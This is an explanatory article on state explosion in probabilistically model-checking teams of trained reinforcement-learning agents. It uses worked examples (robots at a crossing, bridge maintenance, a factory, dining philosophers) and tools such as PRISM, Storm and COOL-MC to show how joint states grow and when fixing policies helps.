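# State explosion in verifying the joint behaviour of several learned agents

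## What does it mean to verify a team of learned agents?

State explosion is the exponential growth in the number of situations a system can be in as the system gains parts. It is a long-standing problem in model checking, a family of methods in which a tool goes through every situation a system can reach to establish whether a stated requirement holds. The problem takes a new form when the parts are agents that learned their behaviour, such as warehouse robots or players in a game, each with a neural network that chooses its moves. Two such agents can each behave sensibly and still collide, so the tool has to check them together, and the pair can be in far more situations than either agent alone.

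Chance makes verification harder. Wheels slip, sensors misread, and some agents randomise on purpose, so the useful question is often how likely a failure is. Probabilistic model checking calculates this likelihood from a mathematical model. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) trace the method to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct. Engineers have since applied it to Bluetooth, airbags, pacemakers and satellites. In robotics, the emphasis has moved from checking a finished controller to using the tool to construct one that meets a specification. Checking matters again for learned agents, because training has already produced the controller and someone has to find out what it does. In *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, Parker describes checking controllers from multi-agent reinforcement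 learning (training several agents by trial and reward) as a natural next direction for the field.

### States, actions and policies

A state is a complete description of a system at one moment. For a robot on a grid, it might be the robot's cell and battery level. An action is something the agent can do in that state. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent chooses an available action in each state, and the next state is then random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Formally, an MDP has a finite set of states S with one initial state, a finite set of actions A, and a function δ, where δ(s, a)(s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Labels such as "goal" or "hazard" mark the states that matter to a requirement. In the running example from *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021),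 a robot on a grid of six cells chooses to go east from one of them. It moves east with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, π(a | s), and draws from that distribution. A learned agent's policy is usually a neural network that takes the state (or what the agent observes of it) as input and outputs an action.

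Once a policy fills in every choice, only chance is left, and the MDP turns into a Markov chain, the induced Markov chain. Each of its transition probabilities is a weighted sum over the actions the policy might take:

T(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · δ(s, a)(s′)

Gross and Spieker (2024) give a small example in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. The action UP leads from one position to the next with probability 0.2, and the policy picks UP with probability 0.3, so the chain makes that move with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. This calculation requires a policy that depends only on the current state.

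With several agents, the joint state covers all of them and the environment they share, and the joint policy combines their policies into one rule for the whole system. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) builds a joint policy for agents that take turns. It adds a variable to the state that records whose turn it is, and a small wrapper program uses this variable to pass the state to the right network and return that network's action. The model checker can then treat the team as a single agent with a single policy, and the result is again a Markov chain. In one of the paper's test games, three trained agents collect coins on a four-by-four grid, and the computed probability that a collision eventually happens was 0.36.

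### What the tools take in and compute

PRISM and Storm are the most common probabilistic model checkers in this literature. Each takes a model and a property as input. In PRISM's own modelling language, the user writes each component as a module with a few variables and a list of guarded commands ("if this condition holds, change the variables like so, with these probabilities"). Storm accepts this language and several others (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020, *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*).

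The user writes the property in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The standard one here is PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic. Three properties cover most of what anyone asks of a team of robots:

- The agents never collide, with probability at least 99%: P≥0.99 [ G ¬collision ]
- They all eventually finish, with probability at least 95%: P≥0.95 [ F finished ]
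- They all finish within k steps, with probability at least 90%: P≥0.9 [ F≤k finished ]

G means "at every step" and F means "at some step". Each can be expressed using the other and negation, so the first property could also be written as P≤0.01 [ F collision ]. The tool returns true or false if the property has a bound, and the probability if P=? replaces the bound.

If the model still contains open choices, a bound must hold for every possible policy, according to *The P operator* in PRISM's manual. For the same reason, Storm doesn't allow a plain P=? on such a model, and the user has to ask for the minimum or maximum over all policies, according to its *Properties* page.

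To compute the probability of an event, the tool starts from the initial state and builds every state the model can reach. It uses graph search to find the states from which the event is impossible or certain. For every other state, it treats the probability of eventually reaching the event as an unknown and writes an equation relating it to the unknowns of the state's successors. Tools mostly solve these equations by value iteration, which starts from a crude guess and recomputes each state's value from its successors' values until the values settle. The result is an approximation with no guaranteed error bound, unless the tool uses a variant that provides one. According to Storm's developers, most techniques need the whole system in memory at once, which becomes a problem as the number of joint states grows.

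### Two robots at a crossing

In a toy example small enough to check by hand, two robots come from opposite sides to a crossing with room for one. Each robot is approaching, crossing or done, so the pair has 3 × 3 = 9 joint states, and n robots would have 3ⁿ. Both robots act in every round and follow the same policy. An approaching robot waits if the other is on the crossing. If the crossing is free, it enters with probability 1/2 and otherwise waits. A crossing robot leaves in the next round. If both are on the crossing at once, they have collided and the run stops.

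| Joint state | Next round |
|---|---|
| Both approaching | Both enter and collide (1/4); exactly one enters (1/2); neither enters (1/4) |
| One crossing, one approaching (2 states) | The first leaves and the second waits (1) |
| One done, one approaching (2 states) | The second enters (1/2) or holds back (1/2) |
| One done, one crossing (2 states) | Both done (1) |
| Both done | No change |
| Both crossing (collision) | No change |

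Let P be the probability of a collision, starting with both robots approaching. In the first round they collide with probability 1/4. With probability 1/2 exactly one of them enters, and from then on they are safe, because the other waits and later has the crossing to itself. With the remaining probability of 1/4 neither moves, and they are back where they started, facing the same risk P. So

P = 1/4 + P/4,

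which gives P = 1/3. Value iteration reaches the same answer in steps: 1/4 after one pass, 5/16 after two, 21/64 (about 0.328) after three, and so on towards 1/3.

The probability that the robots never collide is 2/3. The probability that both eventually finish is also 2/3, since every run ends either in a collision or with both robots finishing, except for a set of runs with probability zero. Finishing takes at least four rounds, two for each robot, and the probability of finishing in exactly four is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The probability of finishing within five rounds is 7/16, and within ten it is about 0.66, close to the limit of 2/3.

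None of the three bounds in the list above holds for this pair. Making the robots more cautious would help with the first. If each robot enters a free crossing with probability p instead of 1/2, the same reasoning gives a collision probability of p/(2 − p), which falls to 1% when p is about 0.02. The robots would then wait about 25 rounds on average before either moved, and the second would wait about 50 more for its turn. The list includes the bound on finishing within k steps to rule out this kind of remedy.

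If the policies had been left open, so that an approaching robot could either enter or wait, the tool could have reported only the maximum and minimum collision probabilities. The maximum is 1, when both robots always enter, and the minimum is 0, when one of them always gives way. These figures are correct but don't describe this particular pair of robots.

### Who moves when

The crossing model combines two small models by parallel composition, following the rules on PRISM's *Composition and synchronisation* page. The global state consists of the local states of all the modules. A module can read the other modules' variables but can write only to its own. When two modules share an action, they take it together and their probabilities multiply. Neither can take it unless both can. Actions that belong to only one module are interleaved, which means they happen one at a time, and in an MDP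 the order is an open choice.

In the crossing example, both robots share a single action, "next round", and the 1/4 probability of a collision in each round is the product of two halves. If the modeller instead gives each robot its own action, their moves interleave. One robot always moves first, and the other finds the crossing occupied and waits. The state in which both are crossing becomes unreachable, so the overall collision probability falls from 1/3 to 0 with the policies unchanged. But if the order of moves never gives the robot in the crossing another turn, the other robot waits forever, so the minimum probability of finishing over all orders is 0.

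Models in which each agent has its own policy, called stochastic games, divide in the same way. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, who alone chooses the action there. In a concurrent game, all players choose at once, without knowing the others' choices, and the next state depends probabilistically on the joint action, the combination of those choices. Turn-based models are simpler to solve, and they suit situations where agents take turns, such as a human operator giving an instruction and a robot carrying it out. They can be misleading for robots that decide at the same moment. Parker notes that turn-based models showed deficiencies in case studies from robotics, computer security and communication protocols. Gross's wrapper is turn-based, which is natural for board games but a substantive assumption for wheeled robots and vehicles.

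### One decision or a whole run

Much of the work on verifying neural networks is narrower in scope than verifying the joint behaviour of a team. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise verification, which examines one decision of a network, from multi-step verification, which examines whole runs of the network and its environment.

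A step-wise check takes a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and determines whether any input in X produces an output in Y. In the survey's example, a robot with a laser range sensor has an obstacle straight ahead. X contains the sensor readings for that situation plus everything within a small margin of noise, and the property is that the score for "forward" is never the highest. A solver either searches for an input that breaks the property or computes bounds on all the outputs the network can produce over X. This check does not involve the environment. A multi-step check starts from a set of initial states and determines whether any run, at any time, reaches an unsafe state, so it needs a model of how the environment responds to each action.

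The two kinds of check have different limits. Exact step-wise verification can cover a continuous region of inputs at once, but it is NP-hard, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Gross and Spieker's method only queries the network in each state the policy can reach, so the number of layers and neurons hardly affects the running time, but the states must be discrete and there must not be too many of them. Marzari and colleagues consider step-wise tools more mature and find no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification.

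The step-wise check misses the collisions at the crossing. The local rule is never to enter while the other robot is on the crossing. Both policies obey it in every state, so a solver would pass them both, yet the pair collides one time in three. Entering a free crossing is safe for a robot on its own, but checking each robot separately does not guarantee the safety of this pair. Marzari and colleagues list multi-agent systems among the open problems and ask when separate checks are enough to guarantee the safety of the team.

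### What "verified" covers

When a model checker reports that a team satisfies a property, the result holds only for the model, the property as stated, and the policies that were checked. Any of these can differ from what was intended or deployed, and the difference can be easy to overlook.

Any verification of this kind is "only as good as the model of the system", according to the RWTH Aachen lecture slides *Quest for correctness*. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a concurrent game in which two robots travel in opposite directions along a corridor three cells long. The robots can crash if they move to the same cell, but for simplicity the model assumes that they never crash when swapping places. In a real corridor one cell wide, swapping places would mean a head-on collision. A footnote discloses this simplification, which is acceptable in a textbook example but would not be in a safety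 case, and nothing in the tool's output would reveal that the model leaves out this collision.

The choice of property matters as much. Two robots that never move satisfy "never collide" with certainty. If the crossing model had let the robots drive on after a collision, "both eventually finish" would hold with probability 1 even though they would crash in a third of the runs.

The policies in the model must be the same ones the robots run. Gross's turn-based method handles a stochastic policy by always taking its most probable action. Gross and Spieker tested this shortcut on an agent trained on a version of the climbing game Crazy Climber. The computed probability of eventually hitting an obstacle was 0 with the shortcut and 1 with the policy's real probabilities. The crossing shows why the error can be so large. If two robots each enter with probability 0.51, the shortcut treats them as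 always entering and gives a collision probability of 1, when the true figure is about 0.34. At 0.49, neither would ever enter, so the computed probability would be 0 instead of about 0.32.

Policies can also change after the check. If either robot keeps training, the Markov chain that the tool analysed no longer describes the pair, and someone has to build a new chain and compute the probability again. In their 2021 survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues listed as a limitation that none of the models they covered could represent agents that learn and adapt.

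## How fast does the number of joint states grow?

The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, because any state of one agent may occur alongside any state of the others. If each agent has k local states, two agents have k × k combinations and n agents have kⁿ. The environment they share has states of its own, such as whether a door is open. With e of these, the upper limit on the number of joint states is

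e × kⁿ.

Each robot at the crossing has three local states, and the crossing adds none, since it is free exactly when no robot is on it. Twenty robots therefore have 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 joint states, about 3.5 billion. Value iteration stores at least one number per state, which takes about 28 gigabytes at eight bytes per number. Each additional robot triples the memory needed, so doubling a computer's memory isn't enough to add one more.

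Joint actions multiply in the same way. If n agents each have m actions and all move at once, there are mⁿ joint actions, and a model that leaves the agents' choices open has to include the possible outcomes of each joint action in every state. Twenty robots that can each enter or wait have 2²⁰ joint actions, just over a million. The outcomes still multiply when the policies are fixed. If all twenty robots are approaching and each enters with probability 1/2, any subset of them may enter, so this state has over a million possible successors. Agents that take turns avoid this, because only one acts in each state.

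### Possible and reachable states

The formula counts every combination of the agents' states, but a model checker builds only the reachable ones, which are often far fewer.

The number of reachable states depends on whether the crossing robots move one at a time or all at once, even when their policies are the same. If they move one at a time, at most one is ever on the crossing, and the others are either approaching or done. That gives 2ⁿ states with the crossing free and n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ with one robot on it. For twenty robots the total is 11,534,336, about 0.33% of the 3.5 billion combinations. If the robots all move at once, any group of them can enter a free crossing together, and all 3.5 billion combinations are reachable. Even the smaller count more than doubles with each extra robot.

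*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives a worked case with three ageing bridges and one maintenance budget. A single trained policy decides for all three bridges, but the combinations multiply as they would for a team of agents. Each bridge has ten condition ratings. The budget has 11 levels, the budget cycle four positions and the calendar 21 values, and a flag marks whether the run has started. The product is 1,848,000 possible states, about twelve times the 156,579 in the full model. Redundant variables account for a factor of about eight, because the year already determines the position in the budget cycle and the flag changes only once. Much of the rest plausibly comes from the bridges starting in good condition and wearing down gradually, so that bad ratings cannot occur in the early years.

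A tool can sometimes find such savings before it builds the state space. *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier, Brafman and Geib, 2013) presents algorithms that start from a known initial state and estimate the reachable states from a compact description of the model. The algorithms then delete variables, or values of variables, that can never matter.

A system may reach every joint state, leaving none to delete. *On the Complexity of Verifying Concurrent Transition Systems* (Harel, Kupferman and Vardi, 2002) describes a binary counter made of n components, each either 0 or 1. The lowest component flips at every step, and each of the others flips only when all the components below it are at 1. Although the description is short and each component is simple, the system passes through all 2ⁿ joint states before it repeats. With 40 components, that is about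 a trillion states.

### Measured sizes

Published models can grow faster than a fixed k would suggest. *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2010) models a randomised consensus protocol, which lets processes on a network agree on a value. The processes use a shared coin-tossing procedure in each round. R is the round by which they should have decided, and K is a parameter of the coin procedure.

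| R | K | States, two processes | States, three processes | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5,158 | 1,418,545 | 275 |
| 3 | 20 | 40,294 | 39,827,233 | 988 |
| 4 | 2 | 20,886 | 150,487,585 | 7,205 |
| 4 | 20 | 166,614 | 2,028,200,209 | 12,173 |

On a PC with 2 GB of memory, PRISM checked each of these two-process models in under six minutes. With three processes it managed only the two models with K = 2, in about 5 and 22 hours. At K = 20 the smaller model hit the 24-hour limit and the larger one ran out of memory. (Checking the processes separately gets much further.)

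A fixed number of local states per process cannot explain the last row. If the third process had simply multiplied the total by k, then k would be 12,173, and two processes would have had k², or about 148 million, joint states. They had 166,614. The third process must also have opened up combinations that two processes never reach, or enlarged the parts they share. The effect of the parameters also depends on the number of processes. With K = 2, going from R = 3 to R = 4 makes the two-process model four times as large and the three-process model 106 times as large. A team that is easy to check with two agents may therefore be infeasible to check with three, and the size of the two-agent model is a poor predictor of the size of the three-agent model.

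The number of states grows more regularly in the bandit game from Gross's turn-based experiments, in which agents take turns choosing between two gambling machines, one riskier than the other. With the policies left open, the largest model that could be checked on a laptop with 16 GB of memory had 23 agents and 100,663,296 states, which is 12 × 2²³. This is consistent with two values per agent and a small factor for the shared variables, such as the turn. A 24th agent would roughly double the number of states, and the tool ran out of memory at that size.

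Memory use depends on the number of transitions as well as the number of states. A two-player Pokémon battle from the same experiments exhausted the memory with 31,502,736 states, fewer than a third as many as the largest bandit game, but it had about 517 million transitions, compared with 247 million in the bandit game. The bridge model has far fewer states than either, but it has 50.9 million transitions, about 325 per state, because up to 63 joint maintenance actions are available at a time.

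### What else adds states

When agents communicate, the joint state also has to include undelivered messages. Suppose each robot can have at most one undelivered message to each other robot, and each message is "yes" or "no". Every ordered pair of robots then has a mailbox that is empty or contains "yes" or "no". With n robots there are n(n − 1) mailboxes, so their contents alone have 3ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ combinations. For three robots that is 729, compared with 27 combinations of local states. For twenty robots it is 3³⁸⁰.

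Memory also increases the number of joint states. If an agent's choice depends on what it saw earlier, the current state of the world no longer determines what happens next, so the model must include what the agent remembers. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, do this for a plan with internal steps by building a Markov chain in which each state pairs a state of the world with a step of the plan. An agent that remembers its last three observations, each with ten possible values, has 1,000 possible memory states, and two such agents have a million joint memory states. Many learned agents use recurrent networks, which carry a vector of real numbers from one step to the next. Marzari and colleagues note that finite approximations of this vector can grow exponentially with its length or with the number of steps considered.

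Tracking time also adds states. In *Strategy Synthesis and Compression for Multi-Agent Autonomous Systems*, Gu, Jensen and colleagues (2022) plan for teams of quarry vehicles whose tasks take an uncertain amount of time. Each state of their model combines a location with the current reading of every clock. The readings are real numbers, so there are infinitely many states and a tool has to group them. Counting time in whole steps keeps a model finite but still enlarges it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' model of Zeroconf, a protocol by which a device picks an unused network address, had 313,541 states without a deadline, 976,247 with a deadline of 10 time units and 2,288,771 with a deadline of 14.

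Finally, checking a property can add states, because the tool may have to record what has already happened. To check that a warning always comes before a shutdown, the tool runs a small automaton alongside the system, with three states: no event yet, warned, and shut down without warning. The tool pairs each state of the system with a state of the automaton, which can triple the number of states. Properties about a whole team can add far more. To check that every robot visits the charging station at some point, the automaton has to track which of the n robots have already been there, and there are 2ⁿ possibilities.

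### What complexity theory rules out

In the worst case, almost certainly no algorithm can avoid this growth. Harel and colleagues report that checking a temporal-logic formula against a system described as parallel components is PSPACE-complete, even for a fixed formula. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the description, however long it takes. A computation that uses little memory can still take exponentially long. The binary counter, for example, needs only n bits to store its current state but takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps to reach its last state. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and researchers widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves them. Harel and colleagues also proved that checking whether one concurrent system correctly implements another is, in almost all cases, exponentially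 harder than the same check for systems with a single component.

Littman and colleagues compare listing every state of a probabilistic model with describing the states through variables, as PRISM's language does. The description through variables can be exponentially shorter.

| Question | States listed one by one | States described by variables |
|---|---|---|
| Does this given plan, which may loop, reach the goal with probability above a threshold? | PL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
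| Does any plan, of whatever size, do so? | P-complete | EXP-complete |

PL and P are classes of problems solvable in polynomial time, while EXP-complete problems provably are not. The question about a given plan is closer to checking trained policies. It can be answered in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can be exponential in the length of the description, so fixing the policies doesn't remove the exponential worst case.

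Finding good policies for a team is harder still when each agent sees only part of the situation. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) showed in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that, for runs of limited length, deciding whether a good enough policy exists is P-complete for one agent that sees the full state and PSPACE-complete for one agent with a partial view. For two or more agents with separate partial views, the problem is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and the worst case probably takes doubly exponential time.

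In their proof, the difficulty comes from a tiling puzzle on an exponentially large grid. The environment picks two squares and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square without knowing what the other saw, and the pair loses if the two tiles break the rules for neighbouring squares. To be sure of never losing, both agents must follow the same valid tiling of the entire grid, so finding their policies means solving the puzzle.

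The problem is easier if the agents hardly interact. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), it drops to NP-complete when the agents' movements and observations are independent and their observations together reveal the full state. Robots that watch each other at a crossing don't meet this condition. All these results on decentralised control concern the search for policies, which training has already completed before verification starts. Evaluating a policy can be much easier than searching for one. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, note that counting interchangeable agents instead of tracking each one makes the computation needed to evaluate a policy polynomial in the number of agents, while the number of candidate policies still explodes.

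### General-purpose remedies

Systems with helpful structure can be easier to verify than the worst case, and most of the field's progress has come from exploiting that structure. The three standard techniques each rely on a regularity that a trained network may not have.

**Decision diagrams** store a set of states as a graph of questions about the variables, and merge any identical parts of the graph. To represent the 11.5 million states in which at most one of twenty robots is on the crossing, a diagram can go through the robots in order and record only whether one has already been found there. This takes about two nodes per robot, or around forty in all. According to *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013), tools built on this idea can handle around 10¹⁵ states and beyond. For the crossing, this raises the limit from about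 20 robots to about 32.

Probabilities compress less well than sets because the diagram can merge two parts only if they are identical, and states with slightly different collision probabilities can't be merged. This is probably why, in the consensus experiments, PRISM could build the model with two billion states in 2 GB of memory, about one byte per state, but could not compute the probabilities. Neural networks cause a similar problem. Even a single neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can need a large diagram, because the diagram must record the running total, and unequal weights produce many different totals.

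**Partial-order reduction** applies to moves that commute, meaning they lead to the same state in any order. If ten robots in separate rooms each take one step, one at a time, there are 3,628,800 possible orders, passing through 1,024 joint states. If the property doesn't depend on the states in between, the tool can follow a single order, with 11 states. This is sound only if no move can block another or change its effect. At the crossing, one robot's entry stops the other from entering, so the tool has to explore both orders. When all robots move at once, there are no orders to prune.

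Learned policies can create dependence between parts of a system that are physically independent. A hand-written controller usually reads a few variables, which a tool can identify from the program text. A network typically takes in everything it can observe, so any visible robot's move may change its next action. In the bridge study, the three bridges deteriorate independently, yet the policy's output is sensitive to the condition of all three, and most sensitive to that of bridge 1. The shared budget may partly explain why the policy depends on all three bridges, but it doesn't obviously explain why bridge 1 has the most influence.

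**Abstraction with refinement** groups states together and checks the smaller, abstract model that results. Each group must allow everything that any of its members could do, so a safety property that holds for the abstract model also holds for the original. If the check fails, the tool tests whether the failure could happen in the original model. If it couldn't, the tool splits the groups that caused it and checks again. For probabilities, the abstract model typically gives a range, and the tool refines the model until the range is narrow enough to answer the question.

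Some good groupings are obvious. Once two robots have collided, "never collide" has failed whatever happens next, so all collision states can count as one. For twenty robots moving at once, this reduces 3.5 billion states to 11,534,337. A good grouping of the inputs to a learned policy is harder to find. If the policy enters from some positions in a group and waits in others, the abstract model has to allow both, so it may contain collisions that the real robots never have. Each false collision forces the tool to split a group, and if the network's decisions are irregular enough, the tool ends up with almost as many groups as there were states. Marzari and colleagues add that with recurrent networks, a group may include memory contents that no real history could produce, which also causes false alarms.

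Training doesn't always produce such irregular policies. When Gross replaced the ten condition ratings of bridge 1 with three coarser ones in the policy's input, the computed probability of a bridge failing within 20 years changed only from 0.03547 to 0.03542. This suggests that a much coarser description of that bridge might be enough. But the model still contained all ten ratings. To make it smaller, someone would also have to group the ratings in the model, even though the bridge deteriorates at different rates depending on its rating, and prove a bound on the resulting error.

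## Does fixing the trained policies make the model small enough?

Fixing the trained policies can shrink a model from millions of states to thousands, because the tool can then leave out every state the agents never reach. But if the policies or the environment is random enough, the agents can still reach almost every joint state, and the model stays about as large as before.

### Building only what the agents reach

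COOL-MC, a tool that Gross, Jansen, Junges and Pérez released in 2022, checks trained policies without building the full MDP. It builds the induced Markov chain directly:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Give the state to the trained network, which returns an action.
3. Look up where this action can lead and with what probabilities, and ignore all other actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every successor that has not come up before.
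5. When no new states remain, pass the chain to Storm, which computes the probability of the property.

The tool also stops exploring where further states cannot affect the answer. In Gross's bridge study, the chain had 27,856 states for checking whether a bridge ever fails, but only 5,174 for checking whether a bridge ever gets a poor rating, because the tool can stop exploring a run once that happens.

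For a team that takes turns, Gross's wrapper program handles step 2, using the turn variable to pick the right network. Suppose the two robots at the crossing take turns, and each has a network that always enters when the crossing is free. The tool then builds these states, in this order:

| State | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Turn | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approaching | approaching | robot 1 | enter |
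| 2 | crossing | approaching | robot 2 | wait |
| 3 | crossing | approaching | robot 1 | leave |
| 4 | done | approaching | robot 2 | enter |
| 5 | done | crossing | robot 1 | pass |
| 6 | done | crossing | robot 2 | leave |
| 7 | done | done | robot 1 | pass |
| 8 | done | done | robot 2 | pass (back to state 7) |

A robot that has finished can only pass the turn on. Gross treats agents that have dropped out of a game the same way. The chain has 8 states, but 16 would be reachable if the robots were free to enter or wait at an empty crossing.

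### Savings in turn-based games

The largest measured saving comes from the Pokémon battle whose full model, with 31,502,736 states, ran out of memory. Gross checked an endgame in which the Pokémon have 20 hit points and one healing potion is left. The chain under the two trained policies had 6,720 states, about 4,700 times fewer than the full model. The check took 401 seconds and gave a probability of 0.65 that the first agent uses the potion.

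The saving was not enough to check a whole battle, with 100 hit points each and a full set of items, within the 24-hour time limit. The game has only two agents, so the growth comes from the length of the fight. Attacks can miss and damage varies at random, so each round adds new combinations of hit points. An endgame with 5 hit points and no potions needed only 213 states. At the speed of the 20-point check, 24 hours would cover about 1.4 million states, so the chain for the whole battle probably has more.

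The bandit game seems to show that the method can handle very large teams. The full model ran out of memory at 24 agents, but with fixed policies Gross checked 100 agents in 296 seconds. If each agent contributes two values, as the size of the 23-agent model suggests, the full model for 100 agents would have more than 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) states, while the chain with fixed policies had 100 states.

It also had exactly 100 transitions. Every state of a Markov chain has at least one successor, so here each state had exactly one. A single simulated run would therefore have visited the same 100 states and given the same answer, that the first agent never loses. With 25 agents the chain had 50 states and 51 transitions, so only one state had two possible successors. These results show that the tool can run 100 networks together, but they give little evidence of how well it would handle 100 agents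 whose behaviour varies from run to run.

Even so, the check slowed from about 0.1 seconds per state with 25 agents to about 3 seconds with 100. Gross reports that the time per state grows exponentially with the number of agents, and that the time needed to query them for actions was the limiting factor in this experiment.

### Chance brings the states back

A little noise makes all 16 states of the crossing reachable again, even though both policies are still deterministic. Suppose a robot's wheels slip one time in ten when it tries to enter, leaving it where it is. If robot 1 slips on its first turn, robot 2 enters first, and the run passes through states that the table above leaves out.

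The bridge study shows the same effect on a larger scale. Fixing the policy reduced the number of transitions from 50.9 million to 227,468, a factor of 224, because only one joint maintenance action remains in each state. The number of states fell by a factor of only 5.6, from 156,579 to 27,856, because the bridges wear down at random whatever the policy does and so still pass through many combinations of ratings. Each state in the chain has about eight successors on average, as expected if each of three bridges either keeps its rating or drops by one (2³ = 8). Ten such bridges would give about a thousand successors per state, even with the policy fixed.

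Randomised policies can remove the saving altogether. Gross and Spieker extended COOL-MC to stochastic policies in 2024. Their version follows every action to which the policy gives a positive probability. They compared it with COOL-MC's original shortcut, which follows only the most likely action, and with the full model, in three single-agent games:

| Game | Most likely action only | Real action probabilities | All choices open |
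|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 123 states, 2.5 s | 496 states, 11 s | 496 states, 0.06 s |
| Crazy Climber | 8,192 states, 146 s | 40,960 states, 1,313 s | 40,960 states, 0.4 s |
| Avoidance | 625 states, 1.5 s | 15,625 states, 1,325 s | 15,625 states, 2 s |

With the real probabilities, the chain had exactly as many states as the full model in all three games. This is probably because policy networks usually end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero, so the tool cannot discard any action. If every agent in a team has such a policy and draws its actions independently of the others, every joint action also has a positive probability.

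Fixing the policy also made the check much slower, because the tool has to query the network in every state. But the result then described the trained agent. In Avoidance, where the agent has to dodge two moving obstacles, the probability of a collision within 100 steps was 0.84 under the trained policy. Checking the full model could only give the maximum probability over all policies, which was 1.

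One possible remedy is to drop very unlikely actions and count each one as a failure. If the dropped actions have a total probability of at most ε in any state, the computed probability of failure is never too low, and over k steps it is too high by at most kε. For 100 steps and ε = 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01. This would help with policies that put nearly all their probability on one action in most states, but would do little for a policy that spreads its probability evenly. The error bound also grows with the number of steps, so it is useless for an unlimited run.

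### Agents that act at the same time

 

A year before the stochastic extension, COOL-MC had a version for teams whose members all move simultaneously. *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) describes a wrapper that extracts each agent's observation from the joint state, queries all the networks and combines their outputs into one joint action. Each agent may observe only part of the state, as long as it acts on its current observation alone.

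The main test is a small factory in which four machines, each with its own agent, have to finish two jobs. Machines break down at random, energy prices change, and the run ends if two machines take the same job at once. The full model has 10,331,493 states and about two billion transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on it after 22 minutes. With the trained policies fixed, the resulting chain had 11,629 states. Checking it took about 2 hours 20 minutes and showed that the team finishes both jobs with probability 0.58 and that two machines take the same job at once with probability 0.22.

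The number of agents also limits what the tool can verify. In a version of the dining philosophers problem, agents share forks with their neighbours, and each decides at every step whether to eat or think. For every state, the tool calls a function once for each possible joint action, or 2ⁿ times for n agents. It handled 18 agents, with 262,144 calls per state, but at 19 the model was too large to parse. With the full model, the tool ran out of memory at 11 agents.

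Much of this computation comes from how the tool works, since the chain may be tiny (with three philosophers it had seven states). A tool that computed the successors of the chosen joint action directly would avoid the 2ⁿ calls. It would still have to list the successors, and their number multiplies when chance affects each agent separately.

### Noise in what the agents observe

Gross and colleagues also used this method to test what happens when an attacker tampers with the agents' observations. The attack shifts each number in an observation up or down by 0.1, in whichever direction increases the network's training loss. As a defence, they trained a second network for each agent, called a denoiser, to restore the original observation. Both the attack and the denoiser are fixed functions, so the tool can apply them before each query and still obtain a Markov chain.

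| Failure | No attack | Attack | Denoiser, no attack | Denoiser and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory does not finish its jobs | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Two machines take the same job | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Factory runs out of money | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Trains do not all arrive | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Philosophers starve or grab the same fork | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

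The denoisers cancelled the attack in the factory and on the railway. In the philosophers model, the team never failed without denoisers, but adding them made failure certain even when nobody attacked. Testing the policies and the denoisers separately could easily have missed this failure.

The figures cover one method of attack at one strength, so they don't bound the damage from every possible disturbance of up to 0.1. Bounding that damage would require a model that leaves the attacker's choice open in every state. This would turn the chain back into an MDP and bring back many of the states that fixing the policies had removed.

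### Are the checked agents the ones that run?

Both team methods check only the most likely action. This shortcut gave a completely wrong answer in Crazy Climber and the right answer to two decimal places in Avoidance, and nothing in the output shows whether an answer is right.

The shortcut does no harm if the agents always take their best action. The factory agents learned by deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the value of each action. After training, such agents normally take the action with the highest estimated value. During training they also explore by making random moves, at a rate that never fell below 10% in the turn-based experiments. An agent that keeps exploring after deployment behaves differently from the one in the chain.

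The computed probability of failure also depends on small details of the software. If the network in the bridge study picks an action that the budget doesn't allow, the simulator substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The probability applies to the deployed system only if that system follows the same rule.

Any further training can invalidate the verification result, even if it improves the agent by other measures. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write and edit the weights of small policy networks, then checked the networks with COOL-MC. In one run, an edit meant to bring the network closer to a set of optimal actions raised its accuracy to 98.4% but broke a safety requirement about fuel reserves. COOL-MC detected the violation, and the language model repaired the network after one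 round of feedback.

A change in the task can have the same effect. Six networks written for two transport jobs all achieved the best possible probability on that task, but only four were certain to complete three jobs.

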